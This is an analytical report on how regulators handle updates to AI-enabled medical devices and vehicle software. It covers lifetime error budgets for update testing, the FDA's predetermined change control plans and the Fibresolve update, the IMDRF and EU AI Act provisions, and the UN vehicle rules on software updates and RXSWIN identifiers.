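Any test on a limited number of patients will sometimes pass a bad update by chance. If an unacceptable update passes with probability η, and G such updates each go through an independent test, Sun and colleagues give the chance that at least one passes as

1 − (1 − η)^G

With η = 5% and G = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A manufacturer that retrains weekly would run twenty tests in under five months. The 64% figure assumes that all twenty updates are unacceptable, which would be unusual. If only two were unacceptable, the chance that at least one of them passed would be about 10%. The risk still grows with every unacceptable update, and a developer who keeps submitting variants will eventually get one to pass.

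Sun and colleagues propose an error budget for the product's whole lifetime. Apart from a small reserve, test number r may use a share of the budget equal to 6/(π²r²). These shares add up to 1 over an infinite series of tests, so the total risk stays within the budget however many updates the developer proposes. With a total of 5%, the first test may have an error risk of about 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. Later tests need more data to meet these lower limits, but the amount grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of r.

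They tested this on two AI systems that analyse data, one for drug studies and one for product experiments, while a language model kept proposing changes. The systems' false positive rate was meant to stay at or below 5%. Without any check on updates, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With the budget, they stayed at or below 4.5%, and the systems' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of what the best valid updates achieved.

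The method needs fresh data for every test. If a developer reuses one set of cases, successive versions can fit those cases more closely without improving on others. In the extreme, a version could pass by getting every stored case right even if it got all other cases wrong. Sun and colleagues avoid this by simulating new datasets, which cost little, but the maker of a medical device usually needs new patients with confirmed diagnoses.

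### Choosing a comparator and a number of tests

Both premises of the argument for locking hold up, but they justify testing rather than permanent freezing. A weaker form of the argument against locking also holds. Many frozen models get worse, though at very different rates and sometimes only in calibration, which supports monitoring and occasional updates. The evidence doesn't show that a model must learn continuously to maintain its performance, and a device that learns only from recent cases may gain nothing.

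An update should therefore be compared with both the version in service and earlier approved versions. The first comparison shows whether the change is worth making, and the second guards against bio-creep, the gradual loss of performance over successive updates. A predetermined change control plan uses the unmodified device as its reference, which sets a minimum standard but does not by itself prevent the loss of later gains.

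All versions should run on the same recent cases. Suppose the original detected 90% of cases at launch but would detect only 84% today because of drift, and an update detects 87%. If the update may score at most 2 points below the launch figure, it fails and patients keep the worse model, even though it beats the original on today's patients. The launch result still matters, because if the device needs 88% sensitivity to be safe, neither version should stay in use.

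The supply of confirmed cases limits how many tests a manufacturer can run. Suppose a test should pass a model with 88% sensitivity only 5% of the time, and one with 90% sensitivity 80% of the time. By a standard calculation, such a test needs about 1,500 patients who have the disease. If 1% of the people screened have it, finding those patients requires screening about 150,000 people.

Fewer, larger updates make better use of fresh cases than frequent small ones, which are also the least likely to be real improvements. Sunaryono tested a stricter rule for accepting updates on 12 clinical tasks. It cut the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement from 20% to zero, but the tasks came from only six sources, too few to establish the size of the reduction. A frozen model also needs fresh cases, because without them nobody can tell whether its original results still hold.

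## Changes approved in advance: the FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, the FDA generally requires a further submission when a device needs to change after sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that has tested an update properly may therefore still have to wait for the regulator before releasing it.

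Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA does part of its review of a device change before the manufacturer makes the change. The manufacturer submits a list of future changes and the tests that each must pass, so the FDA judges the tests before anyone has a result.

### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA introduced the idea in its 2019 discussion paper. A plan then had two parts. The "pre-specifications" set out what the manufacturer wanted to change, and the "algorithm change protocol" set out how it would make and test the change. The FDA asked the public 18 questions, and in January 2021 it published an action plan that made the proposal a central part of its approach to AI.

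Congress explicitly authorized these plans in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, the FDA may approve a plan for a high-risk device in the premarket approval route, or clear one in the 510(k) route. A change consistent with the plan then needs no new submission, even if it would otherwise have required one. The FDA may attach conditions to a plan, including labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. FDA staff noted in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, that section 515C applies to all devices, with or without software, and that plans are optional.

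The FDA then issued guidance for AI devices, as a draft in April 2023 and in final form on 4 December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found little difference between the two versions in the kinds of change covered or the parts a plan needs. The most noticeable revision widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general. The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). Its summary of the reissued version describes the same three-part plan and the same three routes to market, including De Novo.

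The guidance is not binding. When the FDA writes "should", it is making a recommendation, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But manufacturers must follow the statute, so one that makes a significant change outside its plan cannot rely on section 515C.

### What a plan contains

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

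The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each change, the reason for it, and the performance the device should have afterwards. For the alarm software, false alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be global or local. The FDA names three kinds of change that may be suitable:

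- better performance after retraining on new data of the same type,
- new sources of data, such as another make of scanner, or limited new inputs such as a patient's age,
- use in a specific subgroup of the patients the device already covers.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will carry out and check each change. It has four elements. A table in the plan should link every change to the methods that apply to it.

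Data management covers how the company will collect, label and store new cases. The FDA distinguishes training data, used to build the model, from tuning data, used to choose among a few trained versions, and test data, used to measure the result. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training and tuning data, and developers should have no access to the test data. If a company plans to reuse test data, the FDA asks how it will keep its developers from learning too much about them. This addresses the problem Sunaryono measured, in which the best of many candidates looks better than it is.

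Retraining practices specify which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining. The trigger may be a certain amount of new data, a fixed date, or signs of drift. A company that plans to change a neural network's structure, for instance by adding layers, has to justify that separately.

Performance evaluation sets out the study design, measures, statistical tests and pass mark in advance. If the software controls hardware, the tests should cover the hardware too. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Making both comparisons guards against bio-creep. In the alarm example, however, the plan's summary sets the sensitivity margin only against the original device. Unless the full plan also compares each new version with the last one, an update could lose sensitivity that earlier updates had gained.

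If a version fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not put that version into service. The FDA allows a repeat test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is sensible when a laboratory has mixed up its files, but each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. The FDA asks for a statistical analysis plan but does not suggest a lifetime error budget like the one Sun and colleagues propose.

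Update procedures describe how new software reaches devices, how users hear about it and how the manufacturer monitors the results. The FDA asks, among other things, whether users can decline an update, whether the company can return devices to an earlier version, and how someone will check that alarms still work after installation. It also asks whether the company will rerun old patient data through the new model and tell patients if their results differ in a way that matters. If a model's individual predictions can flip between versions, this could affect people who were treated based on the earlier result.

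In the impact assessment, the last part of the plan, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each include only one change, and explains how the tests in the protocol keep the risks under control. It then considers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all.

The FDA recommends limiting the number of changes in a plan so that it can review the plan efficiently. A short list also makes the combined effects of the changes easier to test. If a company can make or omit each of n changes independently, the device can exist in 2ⁿ versions, counting the original. Three changes give 8 versions and ten give 1,024. A company could not run a clinical study on each of 1,024 versions, so it would have to rely mostly on argument to assess the changes' combined effects.

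### Deciding whether a change is covered

Before each update, the manufacturer checks two things:

1. Does the description of modifications list this change?
2. Did the company make and test the change by the methods in the protocol, and did the result meet the criteria?

If both answers are yes, the company documents the change in its quality system (the procedures and records that device makers must keep) and releases the update without prior FDA review.

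If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary rules for modifying devices apply, which may or may not require a submission. If the plan lists the change but the company departed from the protocol, the company will probably need to make a submission, because a plan contains only changes that would otherwise need one. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the correct answer for each test case). The plan then no longer covers the change, even if the new model performs well.

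The FDA's imaging example shows how narrowly a plan applies. A hospital receives an optical imaging system packaged with a drug that makes tissue visible to it, and the software highlights possible cancers during the examination. The plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity do not fall below a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model by the agreed method, and the software then processes images 20% faster. Tests find that its accuracy is statistically equivalent to that of the original, so the manufacturer can release the new version without a submission.

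The plan would not cover a version for use with a different dosing regimen of the drug, because the plan concerns speed, and a different dose could change how tissue appears in the images. The accuracy tests used images made with the original dose. The FDA's recommendations also do not extend to changes in the drug itself. A version that uses data from patients outside the intended population would fall outside the plan too.

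The FDA's other examples draw the line in similar places. All are hypothetical.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within the margin | A new claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | Images from a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
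| Feeding tube check on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung on the same images |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Better sensitivity and specificity overall | A new performance claim for a subgroup of children |

In the alarm example, retraining by the agreed protocol produced a model that could predict trouble, which nobody had planned. Although the new ability is welcome, the company may not advertise it without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions about the future.

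### Limits and penalties

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA believes changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for. It considers most changes to the indications too hard to judge in advance, though it may accept some, such as naming an additional device that works with the product. A plan need not list small changes that would never require a submission, which the manufacturer just documents.

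A competitor seeking 510(k) clearance must compare its product with the version of the predicate that existed before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of privately tested updates from becoming the standard for other companies' devices. A modified version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

The FDA authorises each plan for a specific version of a device. If the company makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it must submit the modified device and establish the plan again. Revising the plan also generally requires a submission, although a shorter form of 510(k) may be enough where well-established test methods exist. If the FDA and the company cannot agree on a plan, the company can withdraw it and still obtain authorisation for the device.

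The FDA counts it as a deviation if a company does not or cannot follow its plan, for example because retraining fails or the new version misses its target. A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded". Nobody may lawfully sell such a device in interstate commerce, and the agency can seek seizure or an injunction. A company whose new version fails a test avoids these consequences if it keeps the old version in service, but risks them if it releases the new one anyway.

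The FDA also depends on the company's quality system, since the company makes and checks each change itself. In the premarket approval route, the FDA must refuse a plan if the factory's methods or controls do not meet the rules. In the 510(k) route, it may withhold clearance only if breaking those rules would probably create a serious health risk.

### Automatic and local changes

The guidance does not rule out a device that retrains itself for a single patient. The FDA includes automatic and local changes in its scope and writes that it "will consider" plans for automatic ones. It will weigh the benefits and risks of the particular device, the change, and its experience of reviewing such plans. Because automatic changes are more complex, the FDA suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them and recommends discussing them with the agency before submission. It says early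 discussions could be especially helpful for implantable devices and those that support or sustain life.

The FDA gives no formula for setting a guardrail. Suppose the maker of Cobbaert's dosing program for Parkinson's disease limits each dose increase to 5% and the total increase to 20%. Four daily increases would be enough to reach the cap, since 1.05⁴ is about 1.22. The manufacturer would therefore have to show that patients are safe at the cap, not just that a single 5% increase is safe.

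The modification protocol is harder to apply to learning on the device. The protocol calls for independent test data, usually from several hospitals, and a reliable way to establish the right answer in each case. A device used at home has data from one patient, and often nobody confirms whether its outputs were correct. Testing the adapted model on other people's data would not show whether it works better for that patient. The manufacturer could instead test the full permitted range of settings before sale, but only if few settings can change.

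The manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify a local change. In the FDA's ventilator example, the company retrains the model for patients with a particular condition, checks its recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned. Labelling has to match the version each user has, including any changes specific to a site, and if the device carries a unique identifier, each new version needs a new identifier. A hospital group with three local versions can manage that, but the December 2024 text does not define what would count as a version if a device changed every night.

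In all six of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer makes, tests and releases the change, and no device alters its own parameters. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise warns that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

### How many devices have a plan

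Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices in FDA databases that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, and the FDA granted the first in the third quarter of 2023, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The share may be growing. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*, a vendor's report that takes its figure from a consultancy, gives 10.2% for new clearances in 2025, though the two counts may define AI devices differently.

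Public information about the plans is incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for four items: a list of modifications, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four for 72% of the devices. Of the companies with a notification plan, 70% intended to change the labelling or instructions, 33% to show a message in the software, and 30% to contact users directly. A clinician who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update announced only there.

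The figures Eglovitch reports do not break down the plans by type of change or by whether a device learns in use, so they do not show whether the FDA has ever authorised a plan for learning on the device itself. In the two authorised plans that follow, the manufacturer develops the new versions.

GE HealthCare (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0 along with a change control plan. The software outlines organs on CT and magnetic resonance scans for clinicians planning radiation therapy. The company expects the plan to help it extend the software to more parts of the body and more types of scan. This sounds broader than most of the FDA's examples, but the announcement is a summary, and the plan covers only the changes the FDA authorised. According to the clearance letter, the FDA reviewed the plan as part of its decision, and changes consistent with the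 plan need no new 510(k).

The previous year, the FDA cleared Contour ProtégéAI+ without a plan. Its record shows that it received the submission on 7 January 2025 and cleared it on 3 February. The company used a "special" 510(k), a shorter form for certain changes to a company's own device. If a company can get an ordinary update cleared in 27 days, a plan saves less time than its supporters usually suggest. However, one quick decision does not establish how long such reviews normally take, and the 27 days do not include the time spent preparing the submission.

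### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve is a cloud service that analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan that still used the terms of the 2019 paper. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. The research team includes staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

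The company made one pre-specified change. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If these data are missing, the software uses version 1. This avoids the problem Siddappa and colleagues found in emergency departments, where adding laboratory results to a model harmed patients who had none. In the test of Fibresolve, 29 of 300 patients lacked the breathing measurement and received the version 1 result.

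Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Version 1 detected it in 34 of them (41.0%) and version 2 in 37 (44.6%). Among the other 217 patients, false positives fell from 29 to 26. The two versions gave the same result for 96.7% of patients, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

However, the plan only required version 2 to meet the original minimum standards (sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%) and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed comfortably on that measure. The 10-point margin is wide, since a fall in sensitivity from 41% to 31% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients that version 1 finds. A model with a true loss just under 10 points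 could still have qualified if the study was large enough to show that the loss was within the margin.

Because both versions were tested on the same patients, differences between patient groups can't affect the comparison. But the company had already used these patients to validate version 1, and their records date from 2005 to 2018. The test can show whether version 2 is worse than version 1 on those cases, but not how either version performs on today's scanners and patients.

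### Similar plans in other countries

Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles for these plans in 2023. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), extends them to a wider group of regulators. The forum wants plans to be focused and bounded, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and managed over the product's whole life. The three parts it sets out for a plan closely match the FDA's, and it also accepts automatic and local changes in principle. The document covers all medical software, with or without AI. It sets no requirements of its own, and the forum warns that some countries may not accept plans.

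Some details differ between countries. The forum notes that some countries may allow minor revisions to a plan without a new authorisation. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a comparison by the insurer Medmarc, reports that Australia's draft guidance excludes vaguely described improvements and changes to the intended use. Japan has had a comparable procedure, IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator confirms a plan for future improvements, and the company then notifies the regulator of each change.

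The European Union's AI Act achieves a similar result by defining which changes require a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any such modification to a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The EU thus covers adaptive models in legislation, while the FDA covers them in guidance.

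The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. When the Act was adopted in 2024, its rules for high-risk AI were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two gaps. The Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes, and its concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate medical device rules, which handle changes mainly through notified bodies and quality systems. A planned change could therefore need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need the notified body's approval under the medical device rules.

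### Objections

A plan can cover only changes that the company foresees. If a hospital adopts a new test or a disease changes, the algorithm may need a change that the plan doesn't list, and the company must then make an ordinary submission. Babic and colleagues made a related point when they urged regulators to rely more on monitoring and less on plans for future changes. The FDA allows for some surprises, since a company can name drift as a trigger for retraining without knowing what will cause it. Plans are otherwise deliberately narrow, because the agency can authorise a change in advance only if it knows how the company will test it, and the company can't design that test until it knows what the change is.

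Others object to the lack of independent review. The FDA does not see the results before an update goes into service, and it does not intend to re-examine completed changes when the company next submits the device. A weak protocol could therefore let through several poor updates before anyone outside the company noticed. However, the company must keep the same information that it would otherwise have submitted, and it faces severe penalties for departing from the plan. Those penalties do not address a protocol that was too lenient from the start, so the quality of the FDA's first review matters a great deal, especially when the plan allows a margin as wide as Fibresolve's.

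*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, supports the plans and warns that without well-designed ones, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients. But if waiting for the FDA were the main obstacle, more than one manufacturer in twenty would presumably have asked for a plan. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to unidentified barriers, because companies with different levels of experience had all obtained plans.

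The work of preparing a plan may deter some companies. The IMDRF acknowledges that plans make the first submission more complex for both companies and regulators, and a company has to do this work before it knows which changes it will want. A company that expects one update every two or three years may reasonably prefer to submit each update when it is ready. Plans become more useful as the number of similar updates grows, as when a company retrains the same model on new data every six months.

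Companies that sell in several countries also have to deal with differences in guidance and authorisation. McCarty (2025), in *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances*, complained that the forum's draft overlapped awkwardly with the FDA's approach, and the final version keeps the same scope. The FDA has one guidance document for AI and a separate draft, from August 2024, for all other devices, while the forum treats all software together. The three-part structure is similar enough for a company to reuse much of its work. But if one country authorises the plan and another doesn't, the company must either delay the update everywhere until the second regulator agrees or maintain two versions of the model.

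## Changes made under an audited update process: the UN vehicle rules

Authorities that approve vehicles under *UN Regulation No. 156* examine how a manufacturer decides on, records and delivers software updates, and then leave the manufacturer to judge which updates need their approval. Unlike the FDA, they do not review a list of planned changes before they are developed.

The Regulation took effect in January 2021. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that "permit software updates". The British government's consultation response *GB type approval scheme* confirms that this means updates "over-the-air or otherwise", which includes those installed by cable in a workshop. The Regulation does not cover vehicles whose software cannot be replaced. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, says the aim is to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant"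 with its type approval. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the European Union has applied the rules to all new vehicle types since July 2024. Since July 2026 they have also applied to new complete vehicles whose makers install updates affecting approved characteristics after registration.

### Approving the company, then the vehicle

A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), the procedures it uses for updates. An authority checks that the company can identify every software version in an approved system, work out which other systems an update affects, find the vehicles it is meant for and inform their users. The company must also show that it protects updates from tampering and has suitable ways to test them. It signs a declaration, set out in *UN Regulation No 156* (*Official Journal of the European Union*, 2021), that these processes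 "are installed and will be maintained". The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority may check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate.

The manufacturer then applies for type approval of the vehicle's update functions. The authority or its technical service tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. If the manufacturer's certificate expires, existing type approvals remain valid.

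Neither step tests how well the car brakes or steers. Other UN Regulations cover braking and steering, and each requires its own approval. The RXSWIN is an identifier that links those approvals to software. The manufacturer defines one for all the software relevant to a given Regulation, and the Regulation's number replaces the X, as in R79SWIN for steering or R13-HSWIN for car brakes. Braking software may be spread over several control units, so one identifier can cover several programs.

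For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions it covers and data for checking that a copy is genuine, often a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single bit of the file. The manufacturer must be able to check that the software on each component matches the register. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port. If the car does not store the RXSWIN, the inspector must be able to read the software versions through the port instead, and the manufacturer declares those versions to the authority.

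### A braking update from start to finish

The *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), published by the Indian test agency ICAT, reproduces guidance from the UN working group on how an update should proceed after a vehicle's registration. An invented example illustrates the steps. An electric car slows down partly with its motor, which recovers energy, and partly with friction brakes. Its maker wants to replace braking software version 4.1 with version 4.2, which relies on the motor down to a lower speed.

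The engineers first look for effects on other systems. They have to examine automatic emergency braking and stability control because both act through the brakes. ICAT includes every system that interfaces with the updated one, but accepts limits on how far a company can trace such effects.

The company then assesses whether the update affects any approval. Under Regulation No. 156, it must consider whether:

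- entries in the approval file need to change,
- the original test results no longer cover the modified vehicle,
- a changed function affects the vehicle's type approval.

The stopping tests used version 4.1, so the company would probably conclude that its braking approval is affected. It must then ask the authority to extend that approval or grant a new one. Once the authority agrees, the R13-HSWIN changes, and the company can release the update.

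If version 4.2 had only corrected a spelling mistake in a diagnostic message, the company could have released it without contacting the authority. The register would show a new version and hash, but the RXSWIN would stay the same. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different software, as long as the manufacturer has listed both versions.

Before releasing an update, the company lists the cars that should receive it, normally by vehicle identification number, and checks that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software. The company records the purpose of the update, the systems affected, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the software passed its tests. It must also be able to tell users beforehand why the car needs the update, what will change, how long installation will take and which functions will be unavailable. The Regulation's requirements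 for the update process do not include asking for users' consent.

Over-the-air updates have further safeguards. The car may install one only if it has enough power to finish and to recover from any failure. If installation while driving might be unsafe, as it would be for braking software, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the update is complete. If someone has to recalibrate a sensor afterwards, the update may proceed only when someone with the necessary skill is present or in control of the process.

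After a failed or interrupted installation, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a "safe state", meaning a mode without unreasonable risk. If the update was to the brakes, the safe state could be a car that will not move. The rule therefore does not guarantee the owner a working car after a failed update, which matters if the car is far from a garage. The user must be able to find out whether the installation succeeded and what has changed.

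Finally, the authority periodically checks a sample of the company's records to see whether the company made appropriate decisions. This is the main check on updates that the company never reported, but a small sample can miss mistakes. Suppose a company releases 200 updates without consulting the authority and should have reported four of them. An auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 65% chance of finding none of the four. A sensible auditor would improve the odds by checking braking software before the radio. But a company can also misjudge an update because it overlooked a connection between systems, and its records may then give the auditor no reason to check that update.

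At the end of this process, the authority has approved a procedure and an identified version of the braking software, but not version 4.3. A company with a predetermined change control plan can make the changes listed in it without the new submissions they would otherwise need, whereas a carmaker must go back to the authority for every update that affects a vehicle's approval. The carmaker does not have to foresee its updates, though, because the same procedure applies to all of them.

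### The dispute over extending the RXSWIN

The original version of the Regulation left the RXSWIN optional and set rules only for vehicle types that used one. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) tightened this in November 2025 by adopting the 01 series of amendments, a new version of the requirements. The vote was 42 in favour and none against, according to the voting record for *UN R156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the forum's documents and meeting records. The amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 for all countries that apply the Regulation, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026).

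GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), a note on interpreting the new text, explains that every type approval assessed during an update of registered vehicles needs an RXSWIN, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for the system. The note also explains that certificates must state which version of the Regulation they cover, because a company may have to change its management system to meet the new requirements.

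The identifier is more useful if the braking approval itself includes it. Zastrow mentioned integrating the RXSWIN into the Regulations for individual systems in 2021 slides, but that work is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to add it to 13 Regulations, including those on brakes, steering and emergency braking. Manufacturers would have to tell the testers which hardware and software influence a system's performance, and the approval form would include the RXSWIN.

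Type approval has traditionally concerned vehicles as they leave the factory, but an update may reach a car years after its model went out of production. The proposal would also let a manufacturer obtain a separate approval for the software of cars already on the road, for example because newer cars have different hardware. Production would not count as finally discontinued while the manufacturer was still obtaining extensions for updates to registered vehicles.

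OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubted that putting the RXSWIN in every Regulation would add much. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), its representative told a UN working party in February 2026 that the change might create circular references, with Regulation No. 156 referring to the braking Regulation and the braking Regulation referring back. France's representative replied that WP.29 had requested the change and that the working party should carry it out promptly, although WP.29 had set no deadline. The circularity looks like a drafting problem, and the later proposal reduces it by taking the definition of the RXSWIN from a separate UN resolution. OICA's doubt about the added value is the stronger objection, because manufacturers already have to keep a register. However, the change would give the authority responsible for the brakes the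 identifier in its own file.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, a later set of edits, would remove the amendments to the cybersecurity Regulation, No. 155, and drop a requirement for automated lane-keeping and driver assistance systems to meet the 01 series. In September 2026, GRVA, the forum's working party on automated and connected vehicles, asked for an amended text for its next session, so the dispute is still open.

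Countries also disagree about who should audit the company. Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority had issued the management system certificate and another the type approval. GlobalAutoRegs lists Germany's proposal that a single authority do both, along with British comments that this would have "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities. Industry associations later warned of double or triple approvals of the same management system. The German concern is reasonable because an authority that relies on another's audit may know little about how the company decides which updates to report.

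### Can an RXSWIN describe a car that learns?

This process works well for a locked model. If a carmaker retrains a pedestrian detector on data from its whole fleet and sends every car the same file, that file has one version number and one hash. The company can test it before release and consult the authority if necessary.

A car that learns by itself fits the rules much less well. Regulation No. 156 defines software as the "digital data and instruction" in an electronic control system, which would include learned parameters. But it defines a software update as a "package" used to upgrade software to a new version, and a car that adjusts its own braking parameters receives no package. On a literal reading, the adjustment would never trigger the company's procedure for assessing updates, even though it changed the approved software.

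The manufacturer could include the learned parameters in the register, but if 100,000 cars each learned something different every night, it would need to add 36.5 million entries a year, and the cars would have to report every change. A hash would also show only that the software had changed, not whether the change mattered, because changing one parameter from 0.5310 to 0.5311 alters the hash as thoroughly as replacing the entire network.

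Alternatively, the manufacturer could treat the learned parameters as stored data and register only the program that uses them. The RXSWIN would then stay the same when the parameters changed, but two cars with the same number might brake differently, and an inspector could not tell this from the number. The manufacturer could also test a few sets of parameters in advance and list them all under one RXSWIN, which ICAT's account of the register allows. The car could then switch between the tested sets but could not learn a new one.

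The question reached GRVA in February 2021. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), Russia's expert proposed treating AI as ordinary software, without its own design requirements, and said that verifying an AI system's performance was impossible. The expert from CLEPA, an association of car parts suppliers, disputed this, citing statistical methods and black-box testing, in which testers examine a system's outputs without looking inside it. CLEPA did consider continuous learning an unsolved regulatory problem when it happens in individual vehicles rather than across the fleet. GRVA ran out of time to discuss the paper and agreed to give the subject priority in May.

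CLEPA's distinction is the right one, because black-box tests of a shared model say little about a car whose own copy has since changed.

In June 2024 WP.29 adopted a paper on AI, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It recommends that software updates from AI functions "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". Read literally, this would apply to a car's own learning if its effects were significant, even if no one had sent the car an update package. But the paper is guidance, and its drafters had dropped the word "resolution" from the title because the document was still immature. Canada and the European Commission thought it needed no endorsement at that stage.

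Someone also has to decide which modifications are significant. Average performance is a poor guide because a new emergency braking model could score better overall but detect fewer pedestrians at night. A manufacturer would need results for each important condition before it could conclude that an update was not significant.

Authorities are not yet well prepared to check such conclusions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), the United Kingdom pointed out in November 2024 that UN Regulations on braking, steering and driver assistance require safety assessments, but that no UN framework explained how to assess AI in a safety-critical system. WP.29 set up a working group on AI the following March. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) lists the group's tasks as reviewing existing standards and research, drafting guidance on best practice, reporting back, and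 considering whether more work is needed, but not writing binding requirements.

### UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving

WP.29 has also adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates their adoption to 24 June 2026. One, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under the 1958 treaty and its type-approval system. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a separate 1998 agreement that also includes countries outside that system, such as the United States.

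A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the two texts rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on three other things, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026):

- **A safety management system.** This is the company's set of procedures for managing safety, and S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that it must cover the system's entire life cycle.
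- **A safety case.** The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes this as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market.
- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** The manufacturer keeps checking how its vehicles perform on the road and reports safety problems.

The general standard is a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers support the safety case with simulations and with tests on tracks and public roads. Authorities therefore have to judge an argument as well as measurements, and two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

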